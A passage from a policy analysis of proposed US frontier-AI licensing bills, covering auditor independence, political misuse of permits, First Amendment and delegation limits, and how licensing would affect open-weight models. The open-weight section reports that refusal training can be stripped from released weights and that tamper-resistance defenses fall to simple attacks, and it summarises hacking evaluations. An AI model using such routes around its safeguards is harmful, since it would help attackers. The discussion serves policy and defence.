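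There is good evidence from another industry that the way auditors are paid matters. In a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

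Assigning auditors and paying them centrally would work just as well for AI. Repeat measurements would work less well, because a second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney, but nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A second team could at least rerun the auditor's tests and look for omissions.

None of the bills is known to have the government assign auditors. Anthropic's draft bans only payment that depends on the result. FRONTIER has more protection. Verifiers could lose their licenses, and they would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules and disclose their funding. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress every year on their independence. The developer would still choose the verifier, however. CAIP's revision lets a federal office reject a weak audit, which helps only if the office has enough experts to recognize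 one.

In all three texts, a sponsor could have the agency collect a fee from each developer, assign the auditor and pay it directly. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would serve much the same purpose by accrediting and funding evaluators through an independent body. This would answer most of the concern about payment, though auditors might still go easy on a company they hope to work for.

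### Using the companies' own release reviews

Laboratories already decide whether their models are safe enough to release, as OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Each company therefore has a standard, even if outsiders can't see all of it and competitors would set theirs differently, so the claim that no standard exists is exaggerated.

An agency could require the developer to submit the same evidence and reasoning that its executives used. This would add little work for the developer and save officials from designing separate tests. Officials could check that the developer followed its own rules, look for tests it ran but left out, and ask why it dismissed warnings from its staff. They could also refuse to let it weaken a published limit shortly before a launch.

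The drawback is that the company still sets its own standards, and lower standards are easier to meet. Khan made a similar criticism of the annual audits in OpenAI's blueprint, which would test whether a developer complied with its own framework. Employees might also write less frankly if they knew regulators would read every review. A minimum standard for everyone would deal with the first problem, but officials would have to write it, and they don't yet know how to do that for alignment. For security and some hacking abilities, they could probably start with the strictest level that several laboratories already accept.

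### Starting with transparency

The remaining alternative is to postpone licensing while collecting evidence. Ball's (2025) draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would have Congress declare that liability law suits AI better than "static regulations or licensure". It would require developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish their testing methods, the limits of their evaluations, how far outsiders could reproduce the results, and the conditions under which they would stop training or deployment. If several laboratories did this for a few years, officials would have much better material for a common standard.

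Transparency is also the easiest duty to introduce soon. CSIS sees a growing consensus among states on published safety frameworks, with laws in California and New York and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But disclosure alone does not block a release, and the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, asked in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* whether transparency and audits would be enough when risks are uncertain and hard to anticipate. Khan warned that Congress could make matters worse by overriding state laws before the federal system worked, because developers would then face neither state nor federal oversight.

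*Certified Safe* supports serious consideration of approval regulation but recommends groundwork before the government applies it to frontier models. A sponsor who agreed could pass a licensing law now and phase it in. Conditions on security and testing would apply after a year. Officials could refuse a model over its hacking or biological abilities only after publishing a test and a passing score for that risk. Opponents could then block the license indefinitely by denying the agency the money to write its tests, so the law should set a deadline for each test. If officials missed a deadline, they could hold each developer to the limit in its own published framework until the official test was ready.

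## Discretion, political pressure and the Constitution

Officials who know how to judge a model can still treat its developer unfairly, and narrow drafting increases this risk. They could stall an application from a company whose chief executive has criticized the president, or approve a weak one from a generous donor.

An agency that handles thousands of applications knows little about most applicants, and outsiders can look for bias by comparing approval rates. Neither protection works when five laboratories file nearly all the applications. Removing a company's name from its file would achieve little, because the size of its data center would identify it. Comparing approval rates wouldn't help much either. Suppose two laboratories each file 12 applications in a year, and the agency refuses one from the first and three from the second. If the four refusals fell at random, one of the laboratories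 would get at least three of them about 59 percent of the time. To show bias, a company would need evidence about its own case, such as an email or a reason for refusal that makes no sense.

Events in 2026 gave companies grounds for this fear. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional. They cited the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California found in March that this was probably unlawful retaliation, although the litigation continued. The dispute was about military contracts and doesn't show that politics lay behind the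 Fable 5 order in June, but a laboratory that needed a license from the same government would have reason to worry.

### Scoring a company's reputation

The 2024 Act would let officials act on a grudge, because they would score an application partly on the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. Mowshowitz concluded that following the rules would not be enough to earn a permit, and that the clause could be "a prelude to denying Elon Musk a permit" or a way to lock out newcomers.

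Reputation has some bearing on safety. A developer that has hidden test results deserves less trust than one that hasn't, and the Atomic Energy Act lets nuclear regulators consider "the character of the applicant". Mowshowitz also argued that if officials must ignore reputation and approve anyone who meets the written conditions, those conditions have to be strict enough to stop a company determined to find loopholes, and every other company has to meet them too.

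Nobody can check a reputation score. Suppose the pass mark is 70 points out of 100 and reputation counts for 15. A laboratory with 60 points for everything else passes if officials give it 10 for reputation and fails if they give it 9. A sponsor could replace "reputation" with a list of facts, such as past violations, false statements to regulators and unreported incidents, and require written reasons for each score.

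### Shortcuts around Congress and the courts

Neil Chilson's complaint that the agency could evade Congress and the courts concerns section 6, which covers the agency's rules. The agency would publish proposals and take comments as usual, but section 6 would change three things that happen afterward.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a major rule normally waits 60 days before taking effect, so that Congress can consider canceling it. The draft would let the head of the new agency skip the wait if a major security risk required it. Chilson's complaint is weak here, because the 1996 law already lets the president skip the wait for emergencies and national security, and Congress could still cancel the rule later. The draft mainly moves the decision from the president to the agency. Mowshowitz found this reasonable, partly because he understood that courts could review the finding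 of risk. It is doubtful that they could, since the 1996 law bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it.

When Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the draft, a new rule would count as different if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. If Congress canceled a rule requiring permits above 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10^25. Frontier training runs would grow by that much in about six weeks if they grow fivefold a year. Mowshowitz called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed. The clause also cites the wrong provision of the 1996 law (section 802(b)(2) instead of 801(b)(2)), so a court might give it no effect. The clause would seldom matter in practice, because canceling a rule takes the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers,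 and a president who has just signed a cancellation can tell the agency not to try again.

The limit on judicial review is more serious. Courts ordinarily strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. If a rule made a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter, the draft would let a court weaken it only on clear and convincing evidence that weakening it would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A laboratory challenging a baseless criterion might therefore have to prove that dropping it was safe, which current tests can rarely show. Rules that relaxed a criterion would get no such protection, so the criteria would tend to become stricter over time. The clause covers only rules, however, so a laboratory that failed to get a permit could still argue in court that officials had applied the criteria arbitrarily.

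The drafters had reason to want speed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect slow rulemaking to be a bigger obstacle to AI licensing than the First Amendment. But licensing doesn't require any of these three clauses. If a sponsor deleted them, the agency would have the same power over permits and would make its rules as other agencies do.

### Year-long emergencies

The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year over a risk to national security, and only Congress could extend it. During that year the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware, order a general moratorium, or take "any other actions" needed against an imminent major risk. These powers would weaken the protections in the permit process, because officials with no good reason to refuse a company's application could still suspend its permit in an emergency.

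Mowshowitz defended the idea reluctantly. He thought a president facing a truly dangerous system would act whatever the law said, and he preferred an explicit power to an improvised one. The draft is stricter than existing law on renewal, since presidents can renew most national emergencies every year without a vote in Congress. But a year covers several generations of models. FRONTIER's orders expire after 45 or 90 days, name the developer and the model, and specify what would end the restriction. A sponsor could borrow these limits for emergency action against a single company.

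### Panels, conflict rules and appeals

The 2024 Act's random panels would protect companies from a few biased officials. If three of 12 judges are hostile to a company and two votes decide a case, the chance of a hostile majority on a panel is about 13 percent. A company that needs three permits for a model would still face at least one such panel about a third of the time.

Random selection gives no protection if pressure from above reaches all 12 judges. The head of the agency, a presidential appointee, chooses them, and Mowshowitz mentions no rule against dismissing them. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make the judges harder to influence, but the Supreme Court has grown skeptical of limits on the president's power to remove officials.

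Conflict-of-interest rules would prohibit the agency's senior officials from owning AI stocks and disqualify anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the past three years. Officials also could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried that these restrictions were too harsh, and the employment rule would exclude many of the people who best understand current models. An official appointed in December 2026, for example, would have to have left the laboratory by December 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The rules would do a good deal to prevent industry capture but little to prevent political pressure, which doesn't depend on who owns shares.

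Appeals to a board and then to the courts deal with refusals, but an official who wants to hurt a company can leave its application undecided. A court can order an agency to stop delaying, but the case would probably take months, and leading laboratories now release a new model about every seven weeks. The Act requires only a yearly statistical report to Congress. A sponsor could also require the agency to publish a reason each time it misses a deadline.

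The Cato Institute thought the private verifiers in the Great American AI Act might help if the government used unfounded safety claims to block "politically disfavored companies", because officials would have to explain why an independent assessment had found no such danger. But the government would also license the verifiers, and the institute worried about regulatory capture. If officials could revoke a verifier's license at will, the verifier would have reason not to contradict them.

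### A permit, an emergency order or a court order

The alternatives to a permit would change what an unfair official has to do to harm a company. Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that court orders under Anthropic's draft would last 45 days and that the draft covers models above 10^25 operations, with a revenue test of $500 million.

| | Agency permit (2024 Act) | Agency emergency order (FRONTIER) | Court order (Anthropic's draft) |
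|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Department |
| Status of a new model in the meantime | Off the market | On the market until the Secretary issues an order | On the market until a judge issues an order |
| When a court can step in | After a refusal and an appeal to the board | After the final order, up to 45 days after the provisional one | Before the order |
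| How long the model stays off the market | Until the agency approves it | 45 days, then 90, with renewals | 45 days |
| How officials could hurt a company | Do nothing | Issue a weak order and let it lapse | Bring a weak case |
| How officials could favor a company | Approve a weak application | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Under a licensing law, officials can block a disliked developer's model by doing nothing, but to help a developer they favor, they must sign an approval that others can criticize. If officials must instead seek an emergency or court order to stop a model, it is harder for them to punish a developer they dislike but very easy to protect one they favor, because they don't have to explain why they never sought an order.

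FRONTIER has several protections that the 2024 Act lacks. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders, and answer a company's request to lift an order within 14 days. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would also have to give the company a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

A company would have little protection in the first few weeks, however. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The company can request a hearing within ten days, and the department then has 30 days to decide, but the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, and a provisional order that short could end before any court examined the evidence for it. The bill exempts claims that the law itself,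 or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. This exception does not clearly cover a company that accepts the law but believes the Secretary acted out of spite, although judges usually resist reading a statute to bar constitutional claims. A sponsor could fix this by letting a judge hear the company within a week.

FRONTIER's ban on using other federal powers against a frontier model also has a gap, because it covers only restrictions based on an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Fable 5 letter cited national security and gave no details, so Commerce could argue that the ban doesn't stop it from sending the same letter again. To prevent that, the ban would have to cover any restriction based on what a model can do.

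### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Requiring a judge's approval in advance protects a company best, but critics of Anthropic's draft think that requirement protects companies too well. The argument for a weaker power is that if officials will use any power they have against companies they dislike, one that is hard to use does less damage.

Bullock gave that premise some support when he criticized the Fable 5 decision for its lack of due process. He also pointed out that the Great American AI Act's value would depend on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and that the department's secretary had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. But he still wanted Congress to pass a similar bill with "somewhat stronger federal authorities", because a later, more serious government could build on even a poorly run office. On his view, distrust is a reason to write powers clearly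 but only a weak reason to leave them out.

Hashim and Nathan Calvin are more worried that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Hashim also objects that Commerce could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model, so once the bill had displaced state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Whether Hashim and Calvin are right depends partly on what the government can lawfully do now. If Commerce may use export controls as it did in June, when its order took effect in about 90 minutes, the draft would replace that power with the power to sue. If a court would have struck down the June order, the draft would give the government a power it doesn't have. Calvin's complaint about the states holds either way, because their courts and legislatures would lose the ability to suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

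Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for. He had earlier written that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

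Distrust of the executive is a good reason to let a judge decide, but not to make the judge wait until a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic's own June framework treated who decides and what standard applies as separate choices, and legislators could have combined court approval with a lower standard of significant risk. A sponsor could return to that version, tell the judge to weigh the harms of both leaving the model available and removing it, and let the court appoint a technical adviser.

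Courts can also move quickly. In March 1979, the government asked a federal judge to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge temporarily blocked publication the next day.

### Is a license a prior restraint?

The order against The Progressive was a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published. American courts are much more hostile to such bans than to punishment afterward. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and two of the justices wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to justify stopping it. The Progressive's case is a rare exception, and it ended without a ruling from a higher court because the government dropped it after a newspaper published similar information.

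Case law supports licensing more than it supports censoring articles, which weakens Will Duffield's claim that the 2024 Act is an "abjectly unconstitutional" prior restraint. Mark and Scher call licensing an "administrative" prior restraint and argue that courts will probably accept it for AI models if the law includes certain safeguards. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development, but the court rulings they cite do support distinguishing licensing from censorship.

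The main ruling, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Mark and Scher derive four safeguards from this and later cases. The law must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, the applicant must have access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

The only safeguard the 2024 Act clearly provides is access to a court. Its criteria include reputation, and it doesn't state what standard is enough to pass. Missing the 60-day deadline appears to have no consequence for officials' decisions, and the developer has to show that its model deserves approval. A sponsor could fix all of these problems and still require a license. Under *Freedman*, the film board had to grant permission within a short fixed time or go to court itself, so a law that gave an AI agency 60 days to approve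 a model or sue would follow the same pattern.

Calling a review voluntary doesn't solve the problem. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong, described the June 2026 order as "de facto" compulsory licensing and the start of a "Prior Restraint Era". It argued that no sensible developer would decline to take part. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1963 about a Rhode Island commission that sent warnings to book distributors. The commission had no power to ban a book, but distributors who feared prosecution stopped selling the titles on its lists.

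### Is a model speech?

These protections apply only if a license restrains speech. A permit to operate a data center does not, but people disagree about whether a license for the model itself does.

Opponents of licensing often cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s, the government treated encryption software as a munition, and Daniel Bernstein needed a license to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It also objected to the procedure, because officials could refuse a license on vague national security grounds, appeals had no firm deadline, and no court could review the result.

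*Bernstein* is weaker support than it sounds. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the ruling isn't binding. The panel also protected only source code, the form of a program that people read. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are closer to object code, the form that only a machine uses, because people don't explain ideas to each other with trillions of numbers. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that researchers write to train a model. If they are right, a law requiring a permit to release weights would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one requiring a permit to publish a training method.

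A model's answers are harder to classify. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, partly because readers have a right to receive it. An early ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was more cautious. A mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

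Even if models are speech, the government may regulate what they do. Courts have upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection, and one court refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of exporting simulation software for a nuclear reactor. A rule that doesn't depend on what the speech communicates must serve an important purpose and fit that purpose reasonably well. A requirement to protect weights from theft should pass this test easily.

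A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen is riskier, because officials would be judging what the model writes. A court might require the government to show a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think a testing rule could meet that standard. In 2010, the Supreme Court allowed the government to bar Americans from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were planning an attack on the United States. That precedent fits biological weapons fairly well. Mark and Scher concede that some courts may find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

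### How much Congress can delegate

Another legal objection concerns the agency's powers. Under the major questions doctrine, courts won't read a vague statute as giving an agency power over a matter of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to shift electricity generation away from coal.

To address this argument, Section 6 of the 2024 Act states that Congress intends to let the agency use "any and all of the methods described in this Act" and that courts should interpret the Act broadly. This should protect the permits, which the Act describes in detail, but it would help less with the emergency power to take "any other actions". In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorize the president's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority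 relied on the major questions doctrine.

A request for broad interpretation can also hurt small companies, because the doctrine is one of their defenses against an agency that tries to stretch a narrow license to cover ordinary AI products. A sponsor could instead keep the clear grant of power over frontier models and add that the agency has no authority over anything else.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided two months after the Center for AI Policy announced the Act, gives companies further protection. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they decide the meaning themselves. If officials claimed that a button for clearing chat history was a new "feature" that needed a permit, a judge would no longer have to defer to them. Congress can still expressly leave a definition to an agency, as the Act does for extremely high-concern systems.

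A more radical argument is that Congress cannot delegate such decisions to an agency at all. The Supreme Court requires only that a law give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. It last struck down federal statutes for lacking one in 1935, and it rejected another such challenge in 2025. The Act's goal of reducing major security risks would probably meet this requirement.

### When narrow coverage helps and when it hurts

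A license limited to frontier models is easier to defend against the claim that it restricts more speech than necessary. One that covered every chatbot and scheduling tool would be hard to justify as protection against biological weapons. But narrow coverage does not resolve the objection about prior restraint, since the order against The Progressive was a prior restraint even though it affected only one magazine.

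If models count as speech, exempting small companies can itself create a constitutional problem. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper, partly because its exemption left only a few large newspapers paying it. In 1974, the tax applied to 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers. A company could argue that a licensing requirement covering only five laboratories singles out speakers in the same way.

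Congress can reply by citing the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but found that a foreign adversary's access to data on 170 million Americans justified treating the company differently. A sponsor of a frontier license would likewise need to show that the covered models are more dangerous than the exempt ones. This is easier to show with a threshold based on capability or training compute than with one based on revenue.

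| Objection to the 2024 Act | Effect of narrow coverage | Verdict | Change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials could punish or favor particular companies | Makes it stronger | Survives | Replace reputation with listed facts, protect the judges from dismissal and publish reasons |
| Rulemaking shortcuts and emergency powers escape normal checks | Little | Aimed at another part of the bill | Delete the 20 percent rule and the review limit, and shorten emergencies |
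| A license is an unlawful prior restraint | Little | Reduced, because courts allow licensing with safeguards that the Act mostly lacks | Set clear standards, enforce the deadline and make the agency justify a refusal |
| The license restricts more speech than necessary | Makes it weaker | Reduced | Limit the tests to listed dangers |
| The license singles out a few speakers | Makes it stronger | Reduced | Base every exemption on lower risk |
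| The agency would claim powers that Congress never gave it | Makes it weaker | Answered for permits, but survives for "any other actions" | List the emergency powers and deny the agency any others |

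## Open-weight models: testing the claim that licensing is a ban

A company that sells access to a model can choose its customers, watch for misuse and switch the model off. Publishing the weights permanently gives up that control, because anyone can then copy them, alter the model and run it in private. Developers of open-weight models therefore object that a license requiring such control forbids open release, even if the bill never mentions a ban.

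The developers themselves accept the main premise. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, and promised to publish its weights. The Trump administration considered acting against such models, and Meta, IBM, Mistral and others signed a letter of protest, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories granted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still argued against prohibition, because open weights let customers keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and avoid depending on one supplier. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

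The letter was about bans rather than licenses, but the fear behind it predates Kimi K3. Fortune (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, worried that talk of doomsday was helping people who wanted to ban open-source research.

### The 2024 Act's criteria, one at a time

Under the 2024 Act, officials would score an application to deploy a high-concern model on eight criteria. Mowshowitz concluded that an open-weight release would "utterly fail" five of them.

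| What officials would score | Can an open-weight release meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model is robustly aligned under plausible conditions | Only in its original form | Users can train the alignment away |
| A plan for tracing the system | Hardly | The developer can record the first downloads but not later copies |
| A plan to prevent use in places without adequate AI safety laws | No | Anyone can send the file abroad |
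| A plan to keep later changes from adding risk | Not with present methods | Anyone can fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools |
| A plan to monitor the system and shut it down | No | Other people run the copies |
| The danger that the model could advance AI capabilities | Yes, if it lacks the ability | Depends on the model |
| The danger that it could survive, copy itself or spread on its own | Yes, if it lacks the ability | Depends on the model |
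| Direct catastrophic risks, such as bioweapons and hacking | Yes, if modified versions also lack the ability | Depends on the model |

An open-weight model can do well on the last three criteria because they concern how dangerous the model is, while the first five mostly concern how well the developer controls it.

Failing five criteria would not automatically mean refusal, because the Act uses a score. The Act sets neither the weights nor the pass mark. If each criterion were worth 12.5 points out of 100, a harmless open-weight model would get 37.5. It could reach a pass mark of 70 without any points for control only if officials gave the three danger criteria at least 70 percent of the weight.

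The permit for model weights is a bigger obstacle. Officials would score an applicant on whether it knows its customers' real identities and limits access to people who hold the proper permits. Since the Act requires a permit to possess the weights of a high-concern model, everyone who downloaded them would apparently need a permit too. Even if officials approved the release, a university that downloaded the weights without a permit could be breaking the law. A sponsor who wanted to allow open release would have to exempt anyone who downloads an approved model from the permit requirement.

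### The open-source clause

The drafters anticipated the objection. Section 8(k) directs officials to consider fairly both the risks of open-source frontier systems, including the difficulty of removing a dangerous model from the market, and the benefits, including "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". The clause also rules out "automatic determinations", so officials would have to score each model on all the criteria.

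Mowshowitz thought open-weight models would be refused permits anyway. If a model is dangerous enough to need a permit, he argued, any reasonable criteria will require control that the publisher of its weights can't provide. He might have let developers share source code or training data, but not weights. He did not object to this outcome, since he regards open weights for such models as incompatible with the law's purpose.

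His argument is convincing for a model with a dangerous ability. But the Act also classes a model as high-concern just for being at or very near the frontier. Such a model might give no meaningful help with weapons or hacking, even after experts have tried to remove its safeguards. Its developer couldn't shut down the copies, but officials may have no reason to want that. In that case, the duty of fair consideration could change the result, and the developer could challenge a refusal based only on openness.

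The Act's strict liability might deter publication as effectively as a refused permit, since a publisher could have to pay for harm done with a version a stranger had modified. But that is an objection to the bill's liability rule rather than to licensing.

### How many open-weight models each bill would reach

The 2024 Act would reach many open-weight models. If a third of the roughly 320 models above 10^24 operations have open weights, more than 100 would be in the medium tier or higher. Most of the general-purpose ones would probably pass the outdated 80 percent benchmark test and need permits, unless the grandfather clause protects them. This makes the Act much broader for open-weight developers than its drafters probably intended.

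Probably between zero and five open-weight models today exceed 10^26 training operations, the threshold in S. 5616, S. 2938 and the July text of FRONTIER. Neither of the two models Epoch AI placed above that level in 2025 had open weights at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. If its successors' training compute grew fivefold a year, they would cross 10^26 in early 2027.

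Meta could have crossed the threshold sooner. Its largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a successor on the same trend would have crossed it in early 2025. But Meta now withholds its most capable models because of "novel safety concerns", according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*.

If the Responsible AI Act's $1 billion threshold applies to a company's total training spending, Meta would need a permit to publish even a small general-purpose model that runs on a phone, while a start-up could publish the same model without one. Applying the threshold to the cost of each model would prevent this.

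S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, expressly counts "releasing an open source covered frontier artificial intelligence model" as deployment. It also counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. Once an open-weight model crosses the 10^26 threshold, a small company that fine-tuned it and sold the result would have to run the standard evaluation and notify the Commerce Department. These requirements would affect few companies today, but might affect hundreds after one popular release.

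### What happens to safeguards after release

A developer loses most of its safeguards when it publishes a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, screening requests and banning users all require control over access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often easily reverse that training. Refusals did little to hinder the institute's tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied after a few more attempts.

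Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests for tamper resistance and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with defenses against it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that simple attacks can defeat such defenses. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users have less to recover, but a determined user may be able to put some of it back. No current method would let a licensing agency assume that a published model will keep its safeguards.

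How much risk this adds depends on what the model can do. The British institute found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it tested, performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to misuse. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

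Kimi K3 was stronger. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

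These results show a real but limited danger. The simulated network had no one defending it, and hacking tests don't measure how much a model would help with biological weapons. The signatories of the July letter argue that open models also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that biology may heavily favor attackers because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense could take years. Both arguments may be right, since software companies can release a fix within days, much faster than a population can be vaccinated.

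### When a ban is the purpose

Supporters of licensing can accept that the law would ban some open-weight models and argue that it should. They can argue that if a model could help a novice cause mass deaths, and anyone could strip out its safeguards, publishing it would be reckless under any conditions. A drug regulator also bans the drugs it refuses to approve. Meta, which releases open-weight models, accepts a version of this reasoning. Its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) commits the company to weighing serious risks before it releases a model. So the dispute is partly about whether Meta or the government should decide.

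The best counter-reply is that the ban would not work, because similar models would remain available from abroad. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights. No American agency can recall them. Amodei argues that proposals to ban American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because it would also be a target.

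The counter-reply is strong when the American model is no more dangerous than what people can already download. American developers would lose customers if it were refused a license, and almost nothing would be gained. The counter-reply is much weaker for a model ahead of the best foreign open weights, because a refusal would keep its abilities out of general circulation until a foreign laboratory published an equally good model. If the gap in hacking ability held, that would take four to seven months. The British institute regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models. That time could be valuable if they use it to repair the software that attackers would target.

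A license can't extend that time indefinitely. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, which an American license for American models would not affect.

### Three ways to leave room for open weights

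The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, which officials could do under FRONTIER. If training compute grows fivefold a year, raising it from 10^26 to 10^27 would exempt open-weight developers for about 17 months longer. But it would exempt dangerous models along with harmless ones, and the dispute would return when the next generation of models crossed the new threshold.

In a staged release, the developer offers access through its own servers first and publishes the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, which it launched on July 16 with the weights due by July 27. The British and American testers published their assessment on July 23, so a government could in principle have had a preliminary result before the weights came out. A sponsor could require, say, 30 days of controlled access, after which the developer may publish unless officials have found a listed danger. The developer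 could meet the conditions on monitoring and shutdown during that period.

The last stage would still be irreversible. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests that developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. This would preserve much of the weights' value for research, but one leak would make them available to everyone. Many open-weight developers would also no longer call such models open.

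Basing approval on measured capability addresses the objection most directly. Specialists would try to remove the model's safeguards, and officials would then test it as an attacker might use it. If its dangerous abilities stayed below a published limit, the developer could release the weights without promising to monitor or recall them. Amodei favors compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

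In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations takes a stricter position, arguing that developers should openly release a model only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". If officials took "mitigated" to require safeguards that survive tampering, almost no frontier model would qualify today. The bill's sponsor should therefore state that a model without the dangerous ability doesn't need such safeguards.

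Some critics would call even this a ban. In a Techdirt headline, Mike Masnick mocked Anthropic's position, writing that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so it would lose little under a strict rule. But a test with a published limit at least lets a developer predict whether a model will pass, and officials could not refuse a model merely because strangers can modify it.

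The limit for open weights should be lower than the limit for a model that its developer can switch off, because tests can miss abilities and withdrawing a license after release would not undo the mistake. A sponsor could also require officials to compare each model with the open weights already available, so that they don't refuse to license an American model because it offers help that anyone can already get from Kimi K3.

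Legislators may need to settle this soon. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Whether the act would ban open weights depends on whether approval would require control over copies of the model.

### Verdict below and above the line

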